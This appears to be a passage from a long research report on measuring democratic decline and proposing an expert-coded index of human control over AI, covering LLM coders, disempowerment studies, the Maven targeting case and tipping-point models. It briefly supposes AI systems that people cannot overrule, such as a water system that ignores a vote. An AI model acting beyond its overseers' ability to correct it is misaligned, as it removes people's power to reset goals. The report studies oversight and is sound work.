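DEED's method of selecting countries limits what it can confirm. A country may never enter the dataset if V-Dem's experts overlooked its decline. If they reported a decline that didn't happen, coders will look for events there and will probably find some, since every democracy has scandals and disputed laws. To test whether precursors predict erosion, researchers also need countries where similar events weren't followed by erosion. DEED's sixth version covers 143 countries and so contains many quiet years, but it leaves out many of the most stable democracies.

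Coverage is thin and uneven. The sixth version has 5,979 events for 2000 to 2023, fewer than two per country per year. The consortium says coverage is better for some countries than others and less complete for recent years.

V-Dem's score for Turkey fell sharply after 2012, but Little and Meng's objective index hardly moved. DEED has few Turkish events before then and many in 2013, when police suppressed the Gezi Park protests, and in 2016, when the government made mass arrests after a failed coup. The consortium uses these events to explain the difference and concludes that the objective index missed a real decline.

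DEED's events make V-Dem's score easier to understand, but they are weaker as independent confirmation because DEED takes its countries from V-Dem and much of its material from Freedom House. DEED also has few events for the first five years of Turkey's decline, which began in 2007 according to V-Dem's data. Unlike violent crackdowns, the early legal steps of a gradual decline often don't attract reporters or end up in annual reports.

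Adding up events is misleading too. DEED does not weight events by severity, so a successful coup and the breakup of one protest each count as one event. A long list may also mean that a repressive government is carrying on as before. And like Scheppele's checklist, an event record can miss combinations such as Hungary's budget trap.

### Language models that extract events

Human coders can read only a limited amount of text, so Wilson, Martin-Morales and Nelson (2026), in *From Text to Events*, used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Their program selects passages from Freedom House's reports for 1990 to 2024, extracts the events, labels them by theme, and classifies what each means for democracy. It produced nearly 200,000 events for 228 countries, or around 25 per country per year.

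Each event links to the exact words it came from, so a reader can check whether the model extracted it correctly. Checking whether Freedom House had its facts right requires other sources. Freedom House has also changed the format of its reports over the years, and a longer report tends to yield more events even if nothing in the country has changed.

### Language models that answer from memory

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) also used language models as V-Dem coders in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*. They gave two models the wording of 54 V-Dem questions, without any documents to read, and asked for each country's 2023 score. The models could not have memorised these scores, because V-Dem released them after the models' training data ended.

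For each country, the researchers measured how closely a model's scores for different aspects of democracy correlated with V-Dem's. The correlation averaged 0.64 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.50 for Meta's Llama 3.1. A model could achieve part of this correlation with little information about the country, because some aspects get high scores almost everywhere.

GPT-4o scored about 80 percent of countries lower than V-Dem did, by 0.28 points on average, and Llama scored 97 percent of them higher, by 0.5. Both models matched V-Dem closely in countries such as Denmark, where its experts agree with each other, and differed from it most where the experts disagree, so they were least useful where V-Dem most needs help. Averaging the two models' scores removed most of the bias, but only because their errors happened to be in opposite directions.

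Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test in September 2026 with three newer models and 53 questions. One of them, JEV, chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each. They also rescored the original two:

| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem | Same score as V-Dem | Same score, where V-Dem's had changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | 54% | 36% |
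| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | 51% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 46% | 29% |

These numbers help show whether the models merely repeat published scores. Only 877 of the 9,041 scores had changed since 2022, so a model that copied the 2022 scores from memory would have been right 90 percent of the time. No model came close to that accuracy, which rules out wholesale copying.

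The newer models could also have been trained on the 2023 scores. If they had memorised them, they should have done nearly as well on the changed scores as on the rest. But GPT-6 Luna's agreement with V-Dem was 14 points lower on the changed scores than overall, about the same gap as for GPT-4o, which could not have been trained on them. The models may still have learned V-Dem's general view of each country from its reports and from articles that cite them. If so, their agreement with V-Dem is not independent evidence that V-Dem is right.

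All five models did worst on the scores that had changed, shown in the last column of the table, and these matter most for detecting decline. Some of the drop may come from borderline cases, which are hard for any coder and also the most likely to change from year to year. But a coder who misses nearly two thirds of the changed scores is little use for following a slow decline. GPT-6 Luna was also overconfident. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91 percent, but only 52 percent of them matched V-Dem's.

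*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) found a similar weakness over longer periods. It compared language models' decade-by-decade scores for the power of civil society in 12 countries with V-Dem's civil society index. For France, the correlation was 0.87 for the levels but only 0.40 for the changes from one decade to the next. The changes are the harder test, because any two series that rise over a century will correlate.

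A model's sources and origin can also distort its scores. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, compared six models with the World Press Freedom Index, an expert-based rating of 180 countries. All six rated most countries lower than the index did, and the gap was largest for the freest countries. The researchers suspect this is because a free press reports its own country's failings, while a censored one leaves little criticism for a model to learn from. If so, a country's score from a model could rise just as its government silenced critics and its press became less free. Five of the six models also favoured their country of origin. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated China almost 20 points out of 100 higher than the index did.

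Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose a more modest role for LLMs. A model with web access would gather background information with references for each question, country and year, and V-Dem's coders would check it and rank its importance. They plan a pilot on the 2026 edition's data and then an experiment during the coding for the next edition. This would give critics the stated facts that V-Dem's scores now lack. But a shared briefing could lead all the coders into the same mistakes, which V-Dem's margin of error would not reveal. Maerz and Weidmann could test for this in the experiment by giving the briefing to only some of each country's coders and comparing their scores with the others'.

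## What an expert-coded index of human control over AI would ask

V-Dem spent two years revising its questions. Anyone using expert coders to track human control over AI would also have to start with the questions, because most measures proposed so far record how much people use AI rather than whether they can overrule it.

### Measures of use

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each of the three systems in which they expect people to lose influence:

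| System | Proposed measure | Does it show whether people can overrule AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | labour's share of national income | no |
| Economy | share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | no |
| Economy | amount of AI spending that nobody supervises | partly |
| Economy | wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with those that rely on people | no |
| Culture | share of popular content made mainly by AI | no |
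| Culture | number and depth of people's relationships with AI | no |
| Culture | changes in how culture is passed on | no |
| Politics | complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can follow it | partly |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy-making and security | no |
| Politics | how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | yes |

Suppose two companies each let AI make 80 percent of their purchasing decisions. In the first, managers stopped the system twice last year and placed orders themselves for a month. In the second, the last employee who knew the suppliers has left. Both get the same score on AI's share of decisions, but only the first could go back to purchasing without AI.

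The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the same objection to many proposed metrics. If programmers let AI write all their code, they may have lost influence or just be getting more done. The website *Tracking AI Influence* has the same limitation, because it gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society.

Measures of use are still worth collecting. Statistical offices can compile many of them without expert opinion, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because institutions need them. A fall in labour's share would therefore be a warning that one source of influence is weakening, though it would not show whether people had lost control.

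### Delegation that people can take back

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggests part of an answer. It argues that delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

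*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, defines disempowerment differently. A person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. By this definition, relying on others or losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. The study gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation.

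The example is less clear if human control includes being able to inspect and refuse a system. A ship's crew that can't navigate without satellites has more accurate beliefs about its position than its predecessors did, but it can no longer refuse to rely on them. This could be a serious loss, but the crew has given up very little if the ship carries a second system from another provider.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This takes four things:

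- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system must pursue goals that fit the overall goal and each other.

This definition does not require people to control AI directly. For example, an AI system might run a city's water supply with nobody able to override it, but always provide clean water. The residents have lost control if control means being able to inspect and refuse what the system does, but they may still have it under Chin and colleagues' definition, because they want clean water and reliably get it.

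The two definitions agree once the residents change their minds. If they vote to leave more water in the river and the system keeps pumping as before, they can no longer reset the goal and have lost control under either definition. But a survey of whether residents were getting what they wanted would have found no problem before the vote. An index therefore has to ask experts what would happen if people wanted something different, much as V-Dem asks whether a legislature would investigate an executive that broke the law.

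Chin and colleagues also point out that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of goal. A ministry may have firm control of its AI system while the citizens whose claims the system decides have none. An index that reports "human control" without naming the people who have it could rise even as power passed from citizens to officials.

### Anthropic's study of conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the first large study to look for disempowerment in real AI use. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgements to the AI, and that the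 user was handing over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

Like V-Dem's scales, this one has a description for each level. For moral judgements, "mild" means that the user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but still decides the answer. "Moderate" means that the AI has become the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" means that the user systematically leaves moral judgement to it.

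| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

The first row corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. Severe forms of the other two risks were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

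The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of people and found that over 95 percent were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-point scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Errors also matter more when the thing measured is rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two thirds of the published figure for distorted beliefs. The filter, however, lowers the measured rate, since it discards slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

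The ratings also involve a conflict of interest, since an Anthropic model rated conversations with Anthropic's product. But researchers can give the same model the same instructions for old and new conversations, so its standards need not drift as those of V-Dem's experts might. In conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

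In the same feedback data, users gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for any index that relies on asking people whether they feel in control, because some of those who have given up the most control may be the most satisfied.

Sharma and colleagues measured what happens to individuals within single conversations. Their study can't show whether a tax office or an army could overrule its own AI systems, and they describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more structural and more permanent than what they measured.

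### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study collective decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They find that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, and they propose three based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. The metrics are how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

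Take a licensing board that decides by a majority of five. Any three members are enough, which gives ten minimal coalitions. The composition of these coalitions changes as AI systems take seats:

| Board | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When two of the five members are AI systems, the three people can still decide anything if they all agree. Replacing one more person with an AI system transfers the final say, because the three AI systems can then outvote the two remaining people on any decision.

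Moon and Boudreaux describe a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. Whether this is a warning sign depends on who is in the coalition, because a jury that must be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors.

A board of five people who always adopt an AI system's recommendation is a harder case for the metrics. If researchers work out the coalitions from the voting rules, this board scores the same as one that never uses AI. Moon and Boudreaux list three routes to lost agency: fewer people in decision-making roles, AI systems with decision-making power of their own, and AI that shapes which options reach the people who decide. The third partly covers this problem, but somebody still has to judge how the board behaves to find out how much a recommendation constrains it.

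V-Dem's method is designed for judgements of this kind, and at least one proposal, *The AI Power Disparity Index* by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, cites it as a model. The index would combine several dimensions of power into a single measure. The paper develops the concept and some example indicators, and recommends that a panel of experts settle the rest. However, the index would compare groups of people and organisations, such as technology companies and civil society. If all of these groups lost influence to AI systems at the same rate, the disparities between them would not change.

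### One question, as an illustration

The following question is invented. It adapts V-Dem's question about legislative investigations to an institution that uses AI, such as a benefits agency or a hospital:

*Suppose an AI system in this institution made seriously wrong decisions. In practice, how likely is it that a human body would detect them, question them and reverse them before they did lasting harm?*

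| Score | Answer | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extremely unlikely | Nobody examines the system's decisions, or nobody can reverse them. |
| 1 | Unlikely | People approve the decisions but rarely examine them. Errors emerge mainly through outside complaints, and most stand. |
| 2 | About even | Reviewers catch obvious errors. Subtler ones usually pass, or the institution corrects them too late. |
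| 3 | Likely | Reviewers check decisions against independent evidence, and the institution usually reverses wrong ones in time. |
| 4 | Almost certain | Reviewers catch subtle errors too, and the institution has shown that it can stop the system and carry on without it. |

A "human body" is any person or group with the authority to overrule the system, including a court or an ombudsman. As in V-Dem's question, coders assume that something has gone wrong. Otherwise, an excellent system that rarely needs overruling could look like one that nobody checks. Coders should also have a separate "don't know" option.

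Detecting, questioning and reversing roughly match the three functions of Chin and colleagues' control loop, and all three have to work. If reviewers had a 0.9 probability of detecting an error, a 0.5 probability of questioning it once detected, and a 0.9 probability of getting it reversed once questioned, the overall probability of reversal would be 0.41, which is a 2 on the scale. Asking about each step separately would triple the coders' work, but it would show that the weak point is the reviewers' willingness to object, which better software for spotting errors would not fix.

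A separate factual item would record whether any rule requires human approval, which researchers could look up. Two hypothetical institutions show why the index should not rely on that item.

The law requires an officer at the benefits agency to approve every decision on a claim. An AI system recommends each decision, and six officers each sign 400 recommendations a day, which leaves them 72 seconds per claim. Last year they approved about 600,000 recommendations and changed 30. Of the 4,000 people who appealed a refusal to an outside tribunal, 1,500 won.

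At the tax office, no rule requires human approval of assessments, and the AI system sends them out by itself. Each week, eight auditors draw 200 assessments at random and redo them from the original records without seeing the system's answer. They may suspend the system and did so twice last year, when staff calculated the assessments by hand for nine days.

The agency scores 1. Its officers hardly ever use their power of refusal, even though the tribunal's figures show there were errors to find. It scores above 0 because the tribunal reverses some decisions, though most people who are wrongly refused probably never appeal.

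The tax office scores 3, even though it would fail a checklist that asked about human sign-off. Its auditors see only a small sample, so they will miss most individual errors, but they are good at finding repeated ones. If a fault affected one assessment in 100, a week's sample would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one case. For a fault that affected one in 1,000, the chance would be only 18 percent in a week but 91 percent over twelve weeks. A coder might hesitate to give a 4, because some taxpayers could have paid wrong bills before the fault was found.

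Not every coder would agree with these scores, but a project could use the two descriptions as anchoring vignettes.

### Testing the reviewers

V-Dem has no true scores to check its experts' answers against, but researchers who study human control over AI could sometimes obtain them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human overseers cases they should flag and counting how many they miss.

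Suppose an auditor slips 50 plainly wrong refusals into the benefits officers' queue and the officers flag three. Their detection rate is 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 16 percent. The top of that range is still far below 50 percent, so a coder who had given the officers a 3 for detection would have to reconsider that score.

The method works best for errors that somebody has thought of in advance. A reply to the post adds that oversight can fail for institutional reasons, for example because staff fear liability if they act, or because the institution responds slowly to a failure they have correctly identified. Planted cases mainly test whether reviewers notice an error. Experts would still have to judge whether the reviewers' superiors would listen, and whether the institution would pay out a year of wrongly refused claims.

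### Human approval in the Maven targeting system

The rule and the practice may differ, for example, in the American military's Maven Smart System. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. AI models find and label possible targets in this material, and Maven displays them to users.

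On paper, people have full control. The news site Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. In the formal process it describes, intelligence staff keep a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war with Iran that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

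On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. People involved in the US military's internal review told Bloomberg, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the recommended targets. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that the specialists who assess harm to civilians had not examined the site.

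David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, and Bloomberg's sources do not contradict him. An officer's approval of the strike would satisfy the formal rule, but the illustrative question is whether that officer was likely to notice that the target was a school. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so the officer would have had to notice before the launch.

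Critics point to the speed of the campaign. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people using them may not have been able to keep up.

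Even at this pace, twenty reviewers working twelve hours each could have spent 14 minutes on every target, and planners could have examined many of the sites before the war began. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making human judgement worse, partly because people can check the AI models' labels. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, the central question is now when human judgement takes place. Careful judgement weeks before a strike could be worth more than a hurried approval on the day, if somebody updates the records in between.

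The outdated record was also a human failure, and such failures are older than AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Human approval did not catch a serious error at Minab, but we can't conclude from this that it worked better before Maven.

A coder who accepted Bloomberg's account would probably give Central Command a 1 for the first day of the war, while one who found CSIS more convincing might give it a 3. In V-Dem's model, that disagreement would appear as a wide margin of error, which is appropriate while the Pentagon's findings remain unpublished. Coders would learn more from data on how often and why officers rejected Maven's recommendations, or from exercises with planted false targets.

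Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An AI check might well catch an outdated label that a tired officer would miss. But if it draws on the same records as Maven, it will repeat any mistakes in them. Officers may also examine a target less carefully once a second system has confirmed it. Coders would need to be told whether an error that only AI can detect counts as one that a human body would detect. A sensible rule would count it if the officers can follow the evidence and are free to act on it.

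### Who could answer

V-Dem can choose among many scholars who study a country's parliament, but very few outsiders have watched benefits officers approve an AI system's recommendations. The people who have are mostly insiders, and they have reasons not to answer candidly. An officer who signs 400 decisions a day would have to admit to not reading them, and the supplier's engineers want the contract renewed. A ban like V-Dem's on experts with close ties would exclude nearly everyone who had seen the system in use.

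A project could instead balance the experts' interests, as V-Dem does when it can't find neutral experts. For the benefits agency, it might recruit a former officer, an auditor, a tribunal judge, a lawyer who represents claimants and an engineer from a competing supplier. Kim and colleagues recommend drawing experts from each group with a stake in AI and using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. This lets people share what they know without deferring to whoever is most senior. It also makes their answers more alike, so the project should keep the first-round answers, which show how much the experts disagreed before they saw the summary.

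In some other fields, inspectors can settle such questions with an instrument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a nuclear treaty distinguished two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from outside. The treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors identified it by measuring the neutrons the missiles gave off. AI has no equivalent instrument, and certainly none that could detect whether an officer thought about a recommendation before approving it.

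AI companies may already have suitable coders in place. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies, some with nearly as much access as an employee. These evaluators could judge whether staff would notice and undo a wrong decision by one of the company's AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is embedded at both companies, so any of its staff who rated both could serve as bridge coders and make the two scores more comparable.

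The evaluators are not fully independent, because the companies decide whom to admit and can remove confidential details from what the evaluators publish. An evaluator who gives a low score may worry about losing access. With so few people inside, the company could easily guess who gave the score, so V-Dem's promise of secrecy would protect evaluators poorly. They also see only AI companies, so their scores would not cover the tax offices, hospitals and armies that use the products.

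Coders may also rely on AI themselves. If they all ask the same model how an agency reviews its decisions, they may repeat the same mistakes, as they might with the briefings that Maerz and Weidmann propose for V-Dem. The model's developer may also have sold the agency its system. Comparing their answers with those of coders who work without AI would help, but this would become harder if fewer experts could do the work unaided. A reviewer who has not assessed a claim by hand for years may no longer recognise a wrong decision, and a coder who is equally out of practice would not notice the reviewer's weakness.

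### Why a democracy index could stay high

V-Dem's main indices record how people gain power and how they treat each other once they have it. Neither has to change when office-holders come to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues think democratic procedures could continue formally while losing much of their meaning. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes such a future, in which elections still take place and "Representatives ratify algorithmic recommendations". The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows what V-Dem's questions would leave out.

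A country's ministers, legislators and judges might adopt AI-written drafts that they no longer have the time or skill to examine. Every adult could still vote and voters would still choose the office-holders, so the suffrage and elected-officials components of the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) would keep their perfect scores. The other three components wouldn't fall either if votes were counted honestly and nobody banned a party or censored a newspaper. The legislature might even investigate the executive more often, because AI would make it easier to search a ministry's files.

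The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) could rise in the same years that officials lost the ability to overrule an AI system. The index depends partly on whether experts rate public officials as rigorous and impartial, and a system that applied the rules consistently would do better on that question than officials who took bribes. In a country with an Electoral Democracy Index of 0.745 and a liberal component of 0.85, a rise of 0.06 in the score for equality before the law would raise the liberal component by 0.02 and the LDI by about 0.01.

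Some of V-Dem's experts would surely notice if people were losing control to AI, but V-Dem's survey has no question where they could report it. The index scores would still change if a government used AI to spy on its opponents or flood the press with propaganda, because V-Dem asks about repression and media freedom regardless of the technology used.

The two kinds of control can also diverge in the other direction. In a police state whose officers compile every file by hand, people make all the consequential decisions, but most citizens have no say in them. The state's LDI would be close to zero. If it then bought an AI system, it could still score a 4 on a question about whether officials could overrule that system.

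## Baselines, thresholds and dates for a loss never yet observed

Even with good questions and willing coders, a project to measure human control over AI would have to put the answers on a scale, combine them, decide how low a score counts as a loss, and date that loss. V-Dem can check its choices at each step against history, because it covers 202 countries and territories, some since 1789, including complete autocracies, democracies that collapsed and democracies that recovered. No society has lost control to AI, so the project would have no such cases to check its choices against.

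### A scale with one end missing

V-Dem's model uses extreme cases to estimate how coders use the scale. Every coder put Germany during the Holocaust in the lowest category for political killings, so the ratings for those years show what the bottom of the scale means. If a coder has only had reason to answer 3 or 4, their ratings reveal little about where they would draw the line between 0 and 1. Pemstein and colleagues note that experts often use only part of a scale when they rate real cases, and anyone who rated whole societies on their control over AI would have to do the same.

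The top of the scale needs a realistic baseline, because human control was never complete. Benefits officers made mistakes and ignored complaints long before software began recommending decisions to them. A project could ask the same question about 2015: if officials had made seriously wrong decisions then, how likely would somebody have been to detect and reverse them? V-Dem's *Methodology v16* argues that historical coding is feasible for democracy because books, newspapers and living memory preserve much of the evidence, and even a secretive regime cannot hide that it held an election. There is much less evidence of whether an officer read a file before signing it, although records of appeals would help.

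*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets a baseline for a single person who takes advice from an AI system. Its index is the value of what the person could have achieved alone at the start, minus the value of what they can expect to achieve as they keep using the adviser, with both values measured by the person's original goals. If they could have reached 60 alone and now expect 50, the index is 10. If they now expect 75, it is −15, so the adviser has helped. Because the baseline is fixed, a slow loss can't be absorbed into it, but somebody has to record the original goals and abilities.

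### Institutions, invented cases and partial losses

A project could look for low scores in single institutions. Some agency probably already runs a system whose decisions nobody examines, which would score 0 on the illustrative question about reversing wrong decisions. Comparing such an agency with the tax office and its auditors would show what separates a 0 from a 3.

But an agency that has lost control differs from a society that has, because a legislature can close the agency and a court can order it to pay its claimants. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A society has no higher level to appeal to, so researchers would learn little from institutions' scores about the lower half of a scale for societies.

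Anchoring vignettes could describe the missing cases. In one invented society, the law allows elected officials to switch off any AI system, but nobody remembers how to run the power grid without AI. In another, engineers could run the grid by hand, but the law forbids them to intervene. If experts can't agree which society has less control, the question is not ready for use. V-Dem applies a similar test and rewrites vignettes that coders rank inconsistently.

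Vignettes can't show how far apart the extremes are. Pemstein and colleagues first assume that V-Dem's vignettes lie at even intervals along the scale, then use the ratings to adjust their positions. How often coders confuse two cases indicates the distance between them, but if coders never confuse them, the ratings show which case is worse and little about how much worse. A vignette also can't establish that the society it describes could exist.

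Partial losses have the advantage that they have already been observed. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several examples of people who lost skill after relying on a machine. After 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies, experienced doctors found bowel growths at a 21 percent lower rate when they worked without the AI. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower in exams they took unaided, while a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such decline. In simulators, 38 to 44 percent of airline pilots who had relied on automation failed basic tests of situational awareness.

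These cases could anchor a question about whether people can still do without AI. They are mild, though, because hospitals and airlines could retrain the people affected and still had staff who could teach them. They also concern only skill, and people need more than skill to refuse or replace a system.

### When one safeguard fails

V-Dem's compromise between adding and multiplying components reflects judgements about real countries, such as Switzerland before women could vote and Italy under Mussolini. A measure of control over AI needs its own rule for combining components, which should depend on how the safeguards work together.

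Reviewers correct an error only if they detect it, question it and reverse it, so an index should multiply the probabilities of these three steps. Suppose reviewers detect 90 percent of errors and could reverse 90 percent of those they question, but never question any. A plain average would give them 0.6, even though they correct no errors.

When a wrong decision can be corrected by separate routes, any one of them is enough. Suppose an agency's own review reverses 41 percent of wrong decisions, and an outside tribunal would independently reverse 41 percent too. The chance that at least one of them corrects an error is 1 − 0.59², or about 65 percent. If the tribunal closes, the chance falls to 41 percent. An index that multiplied the two rates would fall to zero, even though the agency would still reverse 41 percent of its wrong decisions.

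The calculation assumes that the two routes fail independently. If the tribunal relies on the same AI system as the agency, it will often repeat the agency's mistakes, and the combined chance could be barely above 41 percent. Coders would therefore need to know which safeguards share a model, a supplier or a set of records.

Weighting the sectors is harder. A benefits agency decides more people's claims than an AI developer does, but the developer may supply the agency, its tribunal and similar institutions in a hundred countries. V-Dem measures countries and excludes corporations and the global level, which it says may need other methods. An index of control over AI would have to include both, because one supplier's failure could lower many countries' scores at once.

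The sectors also affect each other. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its economic power to influence government policy and public attitudes. An average could also hide the side effects of a remedy, such as an income paid from taxes on AI profits. Suppose this income raises the score for people's influence in the economy from 0.5 to 0.6 but, by making them dependent on the state, lowers the score for their influence over it from 0.8 to 0.7. The average would stay at 0.65.

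If one sector could restore the others, as a legislature can by changing the law, it probably deserves extra weight, but nobody has estimated how much. Until then, a project should publish each sector's score and show the lowest next to any average. The choice of formula hardly affects V-Dem's broad comparisons because countries differ so much, but it could determine how societies rank if most still have similar levels of control over AI.

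### The level of control and the ability to regain it

V-Dem's cut-off of 0.5 for democracy is arbitrary, but researchers can look up what happened to countries that fell below it. Nobody knows whether there is a level of human control below which people could not regain what they had lost, or what that level would be. Kulveit and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2025, and Fujimoto and Benz still listed it as one for military AI in 2026.

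Official definitions disagree on whether a loss of control has to be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. An index based on the European wording could report a loss that people later reverse, whereas one based on the report's wording could do so only once it was too late to do much about it.

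Stix and colleagues avoid the choice by rating severity and persistence separately. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature on both scales and sorted them into three groups: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, bounded losses that are hard but possible to contain, and strict loss of control, in which humanity dies out. They stress that the boundaries between groups are not exact. They leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so their scheme provides no threshold for it. An index of disempowerment could still use the two scales.

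Sienicki and Sienicki likewise separate the capacity to prevent harm from the capacity to recover. In their account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. They add that the capacity to prevent harm has no agreed measure.

Two hypothetical tax offices illustrate the difference. Staff in both approve whatever the AI system recommends, so both score 1 for present control. The first keeps its records in a readable form, can cancel its AI contract at a month's notice, and employs 50 people who calculated assessments by hand until last year. The second has no such staff, and its supplier owns the records. The first could regain control within months if its managers decided to, while the second might need years.

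A separate question could capture this: *If the institution had to stop using its AI systems tomorrow, how long would it be before it could do its essential work acceptably without them?* Answers could range from under a week to never. The illustrative question in the previous section partly mixes the two, because its top answer requires the institution to have already carried on without the system. An actual index should score that separately.

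Researchers could check some of the answers with a drill in which staff work without the system for a week. An office that has little control but recovers quickly mainly needs better reviewers. An office with plenty of control and a slow recovery would look safe on a single scale, but its staff could not quickly take the work back if its reviewers began to fail.

### Models of a point of no return

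Park and colleagues offer the most explicit model of a tipping point. It follows human skill, H, and the share of tasks people delegate, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

Change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Change in D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

- **K** is the capability of AI on the same scale as human skill.
- **α** is how fast people learn, and **β** is how fast they forget.
- **γ** is how strongly people respond when AI outperforms them.
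- **δ** is how strongly they copy others who delegate.

In the model, people learn by doing the tasks they have kept, learn faster if they already have some skill, and forget as they delegate. When K is below 1, the model has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. In simulations with many individuals, average skill stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 when K is 0.85 and 0.16 when K is 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore put the critical threshold at about 0.85, and it stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary their assumptions.

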